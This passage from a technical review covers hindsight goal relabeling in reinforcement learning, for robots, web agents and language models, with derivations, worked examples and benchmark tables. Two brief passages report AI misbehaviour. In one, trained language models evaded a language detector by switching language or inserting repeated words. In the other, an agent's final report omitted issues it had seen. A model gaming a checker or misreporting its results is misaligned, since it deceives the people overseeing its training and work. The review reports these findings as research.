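2. A further network estimates the average return in each cluster.
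3. The policy learns to imitate actions given the state and this average, instead of the return that the trajectory happened to earn.

In the two-route example, lucky and unlucky uses of the risky action would share a cluster with an average return of 0.5, and the safe route would have an average return of 1. Commanding a return of 1 then selects only the safe route. A cluster's average return is a value estimate, so this remedy brings back some of the value estimation that imitation had left out.

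On the gambling task, ESPER and conservative Q-learning, a standard value-based method for recorded data, both earned the maximum of 1.0, while imitation by return earned −0.02. On Connect Four against a random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, imitation by return 0.80 and conservative Q-learning 0.61. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and imitation by return 0.57.

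Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out that two different behaviours can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average would blend them. They instead condition the policy on a learned summary of the whole future. They constrain this summary to contain no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and action already give. Before acting, the agent samples many summaries, predicts the return of each, and follows the one with the highest prediction.

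### What imitating successes optimizes

Imitation of successes has a well-defined objective when there is one goal and one policy made the recordings. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies this case, which includes fine-tuning a language model on its own successful answers. If the recording policy is $\pi_0$, with action values Q and an overall success chance V(s) from state s, Bayes' rule gives the imitating policy as

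$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Russo proves that this policy exactly solves a trust-region problem, which is to maximize a first-order estimate of the gain in success while limiting how far the policy moves from $\pi_0$. The χ² divergence, $\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,(\pi_+(a)/\pi_0(a) - 1)^2$, measures this movement. The recordings determine the limit through a quantity called action-influence, which is the variance of Q over the actions of $\pi_0$ divided by the square of its mean. At every state, the χ² divergence and the action-influence both equal the relative gain from choosing one action with the new policy.

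If the two-route agent takes the risky action a third of the time and receives only the command for G, its success rate is 0.833. The variance of Q is 0.0556 and the squared mean is 0.694, so the action-influence is 0.08. After one round the agent takes the risky action 20% of the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.9, which is 8% higher. The χ² divergence between the two policies is also 0.08.

Exact imitation of successes therefore never makes a policy worse, but may barely improve it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recorded agent picks them equally often, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible gain. A small change in the policy is a warning sign of this, and a practitioner can compute the change from the two policies without running new episodes.

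The guarantee compares the new policy with the policy that produced the recordings. In GCSL, that policy is the average over all commands, so the guarantee is consistent with the decline in the two-route example.

It also assumes that what counts as success is what the designer wants. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 options whose scores lie between 0 and 1. One option reliably scores about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Counting a score above a fairly high threshold as success speeds up improvement, because the reliable option passes much more often. With a threshold close to 1, the other 99 pass more often than the reliable one, and the average score falls.

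Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, show that with a fixed reward and exact updates, the policy converges over many rounds to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. An action that the first policy never took keeps a probability of zero.

In one-step tasks, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum grows only with log(1/ε). After k rounds, each action's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k$, so the odds of the risky action halve every round when the agent receives only the command for G. Learning can still be slow when the actions have similar success rates. With rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the agent needs about 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time.

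For longer tasks with discounting, the proven upper bound is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^p$ rounds, where $p$ depends on the task and can be very large. With γ = 0.98 and an initial value of 0.5 for the best action in the worst state, $p$ is in the hundreds, so the result proves convergence but is little help in predicting speed in practice. Policy iteration, which computes the Q-values and switches directly to the best action, needs only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds.

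### Imitation compared with Q-learning

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, compared cloning of relabeled actions with HER on five tasks with discrete actions. The numbers are success rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds:

| Task | GCSL | HER | HER plus cloning | HER plus selective cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
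| Four rooms | 78 | 86 | 83 | 96 |
| Lunar lander | 50 | 51 | 35 | 58 |
| Push a puck | 45 | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Open a door | 19 | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| Turn a valve | 17 | 20 | 17 | 28 |

HER did at least as well as GCSL on all five tasks, although the difference was large only for the door and negligible for the lander. Adding the cloning loss to HER made it worse on every task. A relabeled action is a reliable example of how to reach the next state, but the route to a later goal may contain detours, which cloning also copies. Zhang and Stadie show that HER's objective already contains a term that raises the value of each action when the goal is the state immediately after it, so cloning mainly adds the less reliable examples.

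The selective version imitates an action only if, according to the Q-values, it brought the agent closer to the goal by more than a set amount. This version did best everywhere. Because the test uses the state the agent actually reached, it removes detours but would also let through risky actions that happened to succeed.

Zhang and Stadie also compared two reward schemes on the simulated Fetch tasks. HER learned much better with a reward of −1 per step outside the goal and 0 inside it than with 0 outside and 1 inside. In theory the two should be equivalent, since adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by the same constant, which is 50 when γ = 0.98. Zhang and Stadie attribute the second scheme's failure to this large offset, which they say eventually makes learning diverge. Initial Q-values may also matter, since values near 0 are optimistic only when the rewards are −1 and 0.

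The advantage didn't appear on the five discrete tasks, where the two rewards did about equally well. A third scheme, which sets the value to 1 when the agent reaches the goal regardless of what happens afterward, also did worse on the Fetch tasks, where the agent has to stay at the goal.

Their theoretical argument for the −1 and 0 reward interprets the Q-value as minus the expected number of steps to the goal, which is reliable only where outcomes are predictable. The formula averages only over the cases in which the agent reaches the goal. In the two-route example, it therefore leaves out falls into the trap and rates the risky action above the safe route.

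In the experiments, the share of episodes in which the achieved goal differed between the first and last state often rose before the success rate did, so it is a useful diagnostic.

### Putting the failures back

GCSL does not use the fact that an attempt missed its commanded goal. GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), introduced in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025), learns from both the goal an attempt reached and the goal it was commanded to reach. It trains a network to predict the chance that an action leads to a goal. The training label is 1 for a goal the attempt reached. For the commanded goal, the label is a learned similarity between that goal and the attempt's final state. The similarity network is trained on recorded trajectories to treat states a few steps apart as close, and states far apart or from different trajectories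 as distant. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted chance.

This prediction is a value estimate, and it has some of HER's bias. If the two-route agent always receives the command for G, and training uses one relabeled copy per attempt and no regularization, the prediction for the risky action is 0.667 instead of 0.5. The prediction for the safe route is 1, so the agent still chooses correctly, unlike GCSL with mixed commands.

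In a navigation task with an obstacle, agents trained only on relabeled successes got stuck, those trained only on commanded goals learned slowly, and those trained on both did best. Zhang and colleagues also briefly trained a policy to always move right and started agents from it. GCSL did not recover, because relabeling turned every rightward attempt into a success for some goal on the right. GCSL-NF recovered almost fully. HER with DQN did not, but its reward came from straight-line distance, so the test is weak evidence about HER with a goal predicate.

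### Hindsight policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. They are close relatives of imitation: Russo shows that the first gradient step of imitating successes points in exactly the policy-gradient direction. Because they are on-policy, they cannot use relabeled copies directly. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, remove this obstacle with importance weights. For N attempts with commanded goals $g_i$, their estimate of the gradient is

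$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g} p(g)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,g)\sum_{t'>t}\left[\prod_{k=1}^{t'-1}\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k,g)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k,g_i)}\right] r(s_{t'},g)$$

Here p(g) is the chance that g is commanded, and t, t′ and k count steps within attempt i. The product compares how likely the recorded actions are under g and under the commanded goal. The environment's probabilities are the same for both goals, so they cancel.

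On a 16-bit version of the bit-flipping puzzle, ordinary policy gradients did no better than chance, but the hindsight version learned reliably. It also learned to push a block with a simulated Fetch arm when the ordinary method did not. In a four-room grid where a fifth of the actions were replaced at random, the hindsight version learned faster, but no method reached a satisfactory policy.

Blier and Ollivier write that this method suffers from a bias similar to HER's. Rauber and colleagues prove that the estimator above is unbiased. The two-route example can test the disagreement. Suppose the policy for G takes the risky action half the time, and θ is the log-odds of doing so. The true gradient of the success rate is −0.125. Now estimate it from 100 attempts at the trap, in which the agent took the risky action 80 times:

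| Outcome | Attempts | Weight | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, reaches G | 40 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.3125 | 12.5 |
| Risky action, trap | 40 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe route, reaches G | 20 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | −1.25 | −25 |

The total is −12.5, and dividing by 100 gives −0.125, which equals the true gradient. The estimator has no hindsight bias because it scores every attempt against every goal. The 40 falls into the trap add nothing to the sum for G, but they still count among the 100, whereas HER leaves most of them out of its records for G. The proof requires every action to have a nonzero probability under every goal. If the policy for the trap never took the safe route, its attempts could not be used to estimate how well that route works.

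Rauber and colleagues modified this formula in their experiments. Learning with the exact estimator was unstable, so they divided by the sum of the weights instead of N, which still gives a correct estimate in the limit of unlimited data. In some versions, they also subtracted a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, to reduce noise. To save computation, they subtracted it only for goals that the attempt reached, and they acknowledge that this generally makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning wrong even with unlimited data.

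This shortcut can produce hindsight bias. Rewards are higher for earlier arrival, so suppose that reaching G earns 10 by the risky action and 8 by the safe route. The risky action falls into the trap half the time and earns 0, so it is worth 5 on average. If the agent takes each equally often, the correct baseline is 6.5, and the risky action scores 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 against +1.5 for the safe route. The shortcut doesn't subtract the baseline when the agent falls into the trap, so the risky action scores 0.5 × (10 − 6.5) = +1.75. This is higher than the safe route's +1.5, so the update pushes the agent towards the risky action.

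Using only a random subset of the reached goals can have the same effect. A safe attempt passes through A and B before G, while a lucky risky attempt reaches only G. If the learner keeps one random reached goal per attempt and does not reweight, it keeps G after every lucky risky attempt but after only a third of the safe ones. Blier and Ollivier's criticism is therefore wrong about the estimator in the theorem but can be right about these versions that need less computation.

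## Relabeling when goals are written in words

In a pushing task, the achieved-goal map returns the box's position, but no such map exists for an instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl". A failed attempt ends in a camera image or a web page, and many sentences are true of it. A model has to describe what the attempt accomplished, which replaces the map m, and a checker has to determine whether the description is true, which replaces the goal predicate. ETHER trained both parts from scratch and needed safeguards against trivial solutions. Newer systems use models pretrained on language, but these can still write labels that are false or too vague to be useful for training.

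### Relabeling a robot's failures during training

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, work with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the robot makes K attempts at one instruction, each attempt i earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and the learner computes an advantage for each:

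$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant. Training raises the probability of actions in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it for actions in attempts with negative advantages. If all K attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

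LfH relabels each group that has a mean reward below 0.8:

1. Pick one failed attempt at random as the anchor.
2. Show its video to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, along with a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes one instruction of under 20 words that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object.
3. In separate queries, ask the same model whether each attempt in the group completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
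4. Train on the group under both the original instruction and the new one.

Suppose a robot fails four times to put the green container in the bowl, but on the first attempt it puts a roll of tape there instead. Under the original instruction, all four rewards are 0, so the advantages are also 0. Under "put the tape in the bowl", the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for the others.

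The robot chose its actions for the old instruction g, so the update needs a correction. The exact one, from the hindsight policy gradients of Rauber and colleagues, multiplies the probability ratios of the current step and all earlier ones. On the robot data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the largest tenth of the products carried 69% of the total weight. LfH uses only the ratio for the current step, with o for the camera observation and g′ for the new instruction:

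$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

Its median was 0.94. This shortcut is biased because it ignores how the robot reached its current state. But the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

### From tape to containers

The initial policy always failed at the first test, closing a microwave door in simulation. GRPO alone stayed at 0% because it discarded nearly all of its groups. LfH found usable labels for nearly 80% of them, including "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open". With LfH, the success rate for closing the door reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%.

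Xu and colleagues then ran LfH on 40 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which keeps familiar scenes but changes what the robot has to do in them. LfH reached GRPO's final level after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. It also did better than a version of GRPO that used a learned reward for progress on the original task. LfH needed about a fifth as many robot attempts as GRPO, but not a fifth of the computation, because relabeling took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors.

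On a physical Franka arm, the team first trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. The policy then scored 0% on a task outside that set, "put the green container in the bowl". After 160 practice attempts, it succeeded in 18 of 32 test attempts (56%) with LfH and 7 of 32 (22%) with GRPO alone. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in testing, but the team trained each method only once, so a second run could give a different gap.

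Before this training, the arm often grasped the tape whatever the instruction was. GRPO can only count such an attempt as a failure. LfH rewards it under an instruction that mentions tape, so the policy can learn to connect the word with the object. Xu and colleagues think the policy then combines what it has learned about bowls, containers and grasping to solve the target task. Their experiments show that the instruction has to match the behaviour, but none tests separately whether the policy recombines skills. When they shuffled the new instructions among groups and kept the rewards unchanged, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring attempts at the original instruction, and assigning random rewards each improved only slightly on GRPO.

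How the learner uses the labels also matters. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) introduced instruction relabeling for language models, with training by imitation and a contrastive loss. Xu and colleagues adapted this method to one group of ten LIBERO-PRO tasks. After 20 training steps, the adapted method succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. This result is weak evidence against the method because a competitor adapted it, but imitation cannot use attempts that failed at the new instruction.

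### Why the checker should be strict

Wrongly accepting a label usually does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by corrupting the rewards of a DDPG agent that used goal relabeling. Performance dropped sharply as more failures were counted as successes, while counting successes as failures did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents given false rewards for following instructions learned more slowly than an agent given no such rewards.

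Pretrained checkers tend to make the more harmful error, which is counting failures as successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model was "overly optimistic" when it judged robot videos with a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false successes in a sample of 40 hand-labeled attempts. LfH uses the "Nothing" and "unsure" options for a similar purpose, and removing either one slowed learning.

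*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much looser check. A language model proposes instructions for attempts in Craftax, and an instruction counts as completed once its numerical text representation is similar enough to that of the current step. Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same outcome, since "place a stone" and "collect a stone" differ by one word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed instructions are sometimes wrong, and they add instructions from hand-written rules.

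A strict checker causes problems if it always rejects the same kind of success. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained language models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. This only delayed learning, but one model switched to Chinese and another inserted repeated words that fooled the language detector. When a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, the model cannot learn that area at all. Similarly, a robot whose camera can't see into a drawer may never get hindsight practice at putting things there.

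### Describing the route as well as the destination

LfH labels describe what a robot achieved, but not how. This leaves the problem Zhang and Stadie found, that cloning also copies detours. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by describing the whole route. Its agent walks through photorealistic simulated buildings following directions. When the agent strays during training, a vision-language model writes new directions for the route it took, using one human-written example as a guide to style. The agent then imitates its own actions under the new directions, so copying a detour is correct if the directions mention it.

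The learner also imitates an expert's actions under the original directions. It weights the hindsight part by an automatic score λ for how well the new directions match the images:

$$L = L_{\text{expert}} + \lambda L_{\text{hindsight}}$$

The agent's success rate rose from 57.2% to 62.6% in buildings it had not seen in training. On a second benchmark with much longer directions, the success rate rose by only one percentage point.

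Human-written directions scored 0.49 on average and generated ones 0.31, so many generated labels probably fit their routes poorly. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the images, because it averages over them and matches landmark nouns to whichever image fits best. Directions that list the right landmarks in the wrong order could therefore still get a high weight, even though the order matters for navigation.

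Kim and colleagues found that fixed weights of 0.1 and 1 gave success rates of 59.1% and 58.6%, and concluded that adapting the weight to each route helps. But the adaptive weights average about 0.3, and Kim and colleagues did not report results for a fixed weight of that size, so part of the gain may come from a better overall weight.

### Agents that browse and call tools

Language-model agents leave a text record of their actions and what they observed, which makes relabeling cheap. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, collected 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks from the WebArena benchmark, along with 500 successes. The pipeline has four stages:

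1. Classify the failure and discard runs with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth keeping.
2. List the facts and results that the run actually produced.
3. Have one model write a request that the run would satisfy, and a second, unrelated model verify it.
4. Convert the accepted pairs into training data.

The training data also include a preference for pairing the run with the new request rather than the old one, so the original failure still counts. The pipeline accepted 2,144 relabeled runs and cost $2.98. These are the success rates of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 held-out tasks:

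| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabeled failures, no confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Relabeled failures, one judge | 25.7% |
| Relabeled failures, two different judges | 26.5% |

Three other models, including GPT-4o, scored 7.6 to 8.4 points higher than when trained only on successes. On ToolBench, where agents call online services, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points.

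Surprisingly, training with random requests beats training only on successes by 2.6 points, or 30% of the full method's gain, even though the requests have nothing to do with the runs. The runs probably teach the model how to operate websites regardless of their labels. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the labels. The second judge adds only 0.8 points, fewer than two of the 200 tasks.

Human raters, who did not see the original requests, checked a sample of the labels that both judges had accepted. They found 97.1% valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. On WebArena, four of 137 labels were invalid, compared with 10 of 169 with one judge. A second judge plausibly helps, but the evidence comes from few cases.

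One of Ding's examples shows what such checks can miss. The original request was for a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them to 8 recent ones, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The other three must have been stale, so the agent overlooked the answer. The new request was for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the 11 issues appeared on the agent's screen, although the agent reported only eight. A checker for such agents should compare the request with what the agent delivered as well as with what it saw.

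*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a system that changes the actions as well as the goal. After each attempt, ECHO prompts a language model to identify goals the agent could have reached and then write a short plan for each. ECHO adds these plans to the agent's prompt for later tasks and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one example, the agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star, and ECHO stores a plan for picking up the star.

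The agent never picked up the star, so the record contains no success at that goal. The plan is a prediction, and checking it means trying it. Hu and colleagues gave 40 such plans to an agent in their grid world, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. Two plans failed because they included impossible steps, and four failed because the agent didn't follow them.

Objects in this grid world stay in the same places between tasks, so an agent benefits from remembering where they are. ECHO earned 80% more reward than a plain agent and 42% more than the next best method. In a simulated office where the agent had to question colleagues, ECHO needed 1.6 fewer messages per question than the plain agent, but its accuracy was 4.6% below that of the most accurate method, which stored general reflections instead of plans.

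### Labels that a program can check

Some written goals can be split into parts that are easy to check. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, train language models on requests with several constraints, such as a word limit, a format and a tone. If a response meets three of five constraints, the learner deletes the other two from the request and rewards the response under the shortened request. It also keeps the response as a failure under the full request. Code checks constraints such as length, and a judge model checks others, such as style.

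Relabeling selected failures raised a small Llama model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 71.2% to 83.6%. Rewarding the share of constraints met, without relabeling, gave 79.1%. Relabeling randomly chosen failures gave 79.9%, so most of the advantage over training without relabeling on this test came from choosing which failures to replay. The selection rule favours varied responses at first and later those that meet more constraints.

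In arithmetic puzzles, relabeled goals can be checked exactly. Suppose a language model must combine 2, 5 and 7, using each once, to make 24. If it writes 5 × 7 − 2, which is 33, the learner can change the target to 33 and count the expression as correct. This is legitimate because a calculator can confirm the result, the target can be changed freely, and the expression still follows the other rules. A failed proof that establishes a different theorem can be relabeled in the same way, provided a proof checker confirms it.

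The method becomes circular if the model's own stated result sets the new target. Suppose the model writes that 5 × 7 is 36 and that subtracting 2 leaves 34. Changing the target to 34 would reward the multiplication error, and even changing it to 33, the true value of the expression, would reward text that contains a false step. A question such as "What is 17 × 23?" can't be relabeled at all, because its answer is fixed at 391. If the model answers 381, relabeling would just mark a wrong answer as correct.

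The written reasoning can also conflict with the new problem. Reasoning that includes "33 is too high, I need 24" makes no sense as a solution for a target of 33. The learner can avoid this by using 33 only to create a new puzzle, which the model attempts from scratch. The old text earns no reward, and the calculator scores the new attempts as usual.

### False, vague and lucky labels

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the drawer". The robot bumps the cup, which slides across the table and stops on a plate. The same bump would leave the cup on the plate one time in ten. A model might describe the attempt in any of these ways:

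| Label | Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the cup and put it on the plate" | False, because the robot never lifted the cup | Rewards bumping as if it were lifting |
| "Move the cup" | Vague, because almost every attempt does this | Hardly distinguishes one action from another |
| "Put the cup on the plate" | True, but only by luck | Makes bumping look like a reliable method |

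**False labels** are the most studied error. Ding measured them with human raters, Kim and colleagues used only an automatic score, and Xu and colleagues report no accuracy figure. One of Xu and colleagues' example labels is false. After a failed attempt to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the model described the robot as pouring out the bottle's contents. LfH also uses the same model to write and check labels, so a label based on a misreading of the video can pass the check. In Ding's tests, 4.4% of accepted labels were invalid when one model did both jobs, compared with 2.9% when two different models did them.

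**Vague labels** pass checks that only test whether a label is true. A system that labeled every attempt "do something with the cup" could score 100% with human raters. One way to measure vagueness is to ask the checker whether the label also fits other attempts. If a label is true of a fraction q of them, learning that it holds gives $-\log_2 q$ bits of information, which is 0.15 bits for q = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

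None of these papers reports such a measurement. Ding's relabeled requests cover 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the original successes, but a varied set of requests can still be vague. Deleting constraints weakens a request by design, though Zhang and colleagues limit this by preferring responses that meet more constraints. LfH already collects the data needed for the measurement, because it scores every attempt in a group against the same label. If all of them succeed, the advantages are 0 and the vague label has no effect, but imitation would still train on it.

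**Lucky labels** bring back hindsight bias, and a more accurate judge doesn't help because the label is true. In the two-route example, a perfect judge would accept a lucky use of the risky action as a way to reach G, but the best policy always takes the safe route. This contradicts Ding's argument that, with a perfect judge, the best policy could have produced every accepted pair.

The bias is a practical concern on ToolBench, where a quarter of the failures come from tool errors, largely because the online services are unreliable. The rule-based version of Ding's first stage discards those runs, so a run that relied on an unreliable service can enter the relabeled data only if the service happened to work.

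LfH reduces this bias by scoring the whole group against one label. Suppose all eight attempts in a group bump the cup in the same way, and the anchor's cup lands on the plate. The anchor succeeds by construction and each of the others has a 10% chance, so the expected success rate in the group is

$$\frac{1 + 7 \times 0.1}{8} = 0.21$$

This is still twice the true rate, but labeling and keeping only the lucky attempt would give a rate of 1. If only the anchor succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. The advantages sum to zero, so if all the attempts have identical actions, their updates cancel and training doesn't favor bumping. They don't cancel if the anchor is the only attempt that bumped the cup, because the group then contains no failed bumps.

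None of the papers measured how often a label describes an outcome that happened by luck. Hu and colleagues' trial of 40 plans comes closest, but it ran in a grid world with fixed object positions, where luck has little effect. On a robot or a live website, if a label holds only one time in ten, repeating the recorded actions even a few times would usually show that it is unreliable.

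## What relabeling shows about learning met-or-not-met goals

A goal that an attempt either meets or misses is hard to learn when every attempt misses it, because every attempt then earns the same rewards. Relabeling makes such goals learnable by testing the attempts against a family of related goals, which adds variation to the rewards. The predicate is still a yes-or-no test and the rewards are still −1 and 0, so the yes-or-no form can't be what blocks learning.

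Information theory gives a measure of this shortage. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its outcome carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one full bit when p is one half. For an untrained agent on the row of 13 bits, it is at most 0.018 bits, and on the row of 40 bits it is about a billionth of a bit. With HER, as Andrychowicz and colleagues point out, at least half of the replayed trajectories contain a reward other than −1.

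The extra information comes from the designer, who supplied a predicate that works for every goal in the family. The learner can use it to check whether an old attempt met goals other than the one commanded. An agent that receives only a success signal for the commanded goal can't make this check.

### When a family of goals helps

Practice on achieved goals helps with the goal the user wants only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail:

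| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Attempts satisfy goals in the family, and not always the same one | The gripper never touches the box, so every attempt achieves the box's starting position |
| The learner can name a goal the attempt satisfied, or test all the goals | A web form returns only "accepted" or "rejected", and the learner has no other test |
| What the agent learns carries over to the wanted goal | A safe opens for one combination, and practice at dialling others does not reveal it |
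| Achieved goals spread towards the wanted goal | All the targets are in the air, and the robot has never lifted the box |

Relabeling can't help the agent open the safe. If it dials 17-4-32 and the door stays shut, the attempt still meets the goal "the dial went to 17, 4 and 32", so relabeling can teach the agent to dial any combination on request. But the agent still doesn't know which combination to dial, and nothing it has achieved resembles an open safe. The row of bits would be just as hard if the agent couldn't see the target pattern. HER solves the 50-bit version because the network receives the target as an input. Without that input, an agent that could produce any pattern would still have to try over 500 trillion of them on average.

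Whether practice on nearby goals carries over to more distant ones depends partly on the network's depth. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on more distant goals. Networks with 4 layers solved only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest, which required joining several short routes into a route of about 6 units.

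The spread of achieved goals matters because chance alone rarely takes an agent far. Imagine ten rooms in a row, each with four doors. One door leads to the next room and the other three end the attempt. A random agent gets through all ten rooms about once in a million attempts, but through the first five about once in a thousand. If the agent instead learns from each new success how to return to the deepest room it has reached, then tries a random door there, each further room takes four attempts on average and the whole row takes about 40.

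HER partly produces this progression. Andrychowicz and colleagues call it an implicit curriculum, because the replayed goals shift from ones a random agent can achieve to harder ones as the agent improves. But HER does not send the agent to the deepest room. If the command is always the tenth room, the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalizes to a goal it has never reached. In *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Lyu and Sato (2024) also criticize HER for relying on random exploration to reach the task's goals, because the chance of reaching them this way falls exponentially with distance. They build on maximum entropy gain exploration (MEGA), which temporarily replaces a goal that is too hard with an achieved goal from a rarely visited area. The region the agent can reach then grows until it covers the goals the user wants.

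### How many attempts relabeling saves

*Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Kucukelbir, 2021) works out the saving in a simple case where each attempt is a single action. There are k actions and k goals, and each action achieves exactly one goal. Each goal is commanded equally often, and the untrained policy picks each action with probability 1/k. The learner uses a policy gradient, so each attempt gives it a noisy estimate of how to adjust the policy.

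For example, only action 7 achieves goal 7. Without hindsight, the agent succeeds at goal 7 only when that goal is the command and it happens to pick action 7, which has probability 1/k². With hindsight, picking action 7 counts as a success at goal 7 whatever the command was, so the probability is 1/k.

The expected adjustment is about 1/k² in both cases, once the hindsight estimate has been divided by k to put it on the same scale. The variance is about 1/k² without hindsight and 1/k³ with it. The relative errors, meaning the standard deviation divided by the expected value, are therefore

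$$\frac{\sqrt{1/k^2}}{1/k^2} = k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{1/k^3}}{1/k^2} = \sqrt{k}$$

Averaging over n attempts divides the error by √n. With k goals, the learner needs about k² attempts without hindsight, or about k with it, to bring the relative error down to 1. For 100 goals, that is about 10,000 attempts compared with 100. Subtracting a baseline to reduce the noise does not change how fast these numbers grow with k.

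This result describes how accurate a gradient estimate is for an untrained policy, not how many attempts it takes to learn the task. But a simple count suggests that learning the whole task scales similarly. A learner that tries the actions one by one, starting over for each goal, needs 50.5 attempts per goal on average, or 5,050 for 100 goals. With relabeling it needs 100 in total, because trying every action once shows what each one achieves.

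But if the user cares only about goal 7, relabeling saves nothing here. The agent still has to try actions until it finds the right one, and knowing that action 12 achieves goal 12 doesn't help it do that. The k² result depends on the user wanting many goals. Relabeling can help with a single goal only if knowledge about other goals carries over to it, and in this example none does.

Tang and Kucukelbir also prove that the success rate after training is at least the share of goals that appear in the relabeled data. They assume a policy stored as a table, evenly spread goals and a perfect fit to the data. The proof also relies on the claim that an agent which imitates its past successes at a goal will always reach that goal. This claim is false in the two-route example, where some of those successes were lucky.

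Even where the guarantee holds, the success rate it guarantees can be tiny. HER solves the 50-bit puzzle by generalizing, but 160,000 episodes reach so few of the patterns that the guaranteed success rate is below one in a hundred million.

### A yes-or-no goal gives a graded value

The predicate only separates success from failure, but the values that an agent learns from it also measure how far away success is. Suppose the agent will take d more steps that end outside the goal, then reach it and stay. With a reward of −1 for each of those steps and 0 afterwards, the value of its current state is

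$$V = -\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

The gain from being one step closer, V(d) − V(d + 1), is $\gamma^d$. For γ = 0.98:

| Steps that end outside the goal | Value | Gain from being one step closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | −9.1 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −31.8 | 0.37 |
| 200 | −49.1 | 0.02 |
| Never arrives | −50 | – |

For instance, a state with 10 such steps to go is worth 0.98⁹ = 0.83 less than a state with 9.

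The agent learns these distances through Bellman updates, which pass the value of reaching the goal back one step at a time, so the designer never supplies them. In a maze, correct values reflect the number of steps along the corridors, so following them avoids the dead ends that trap an agent rewarded for reducing straight-line distance. But a weak learner may not find the correct values. In a maze where the ant first had to walk away from the goal, Wang and colleagues found that a 4-layer network's estimates followed straight-line distance, even through a wall, while a 64-layer network's followed the corridor.

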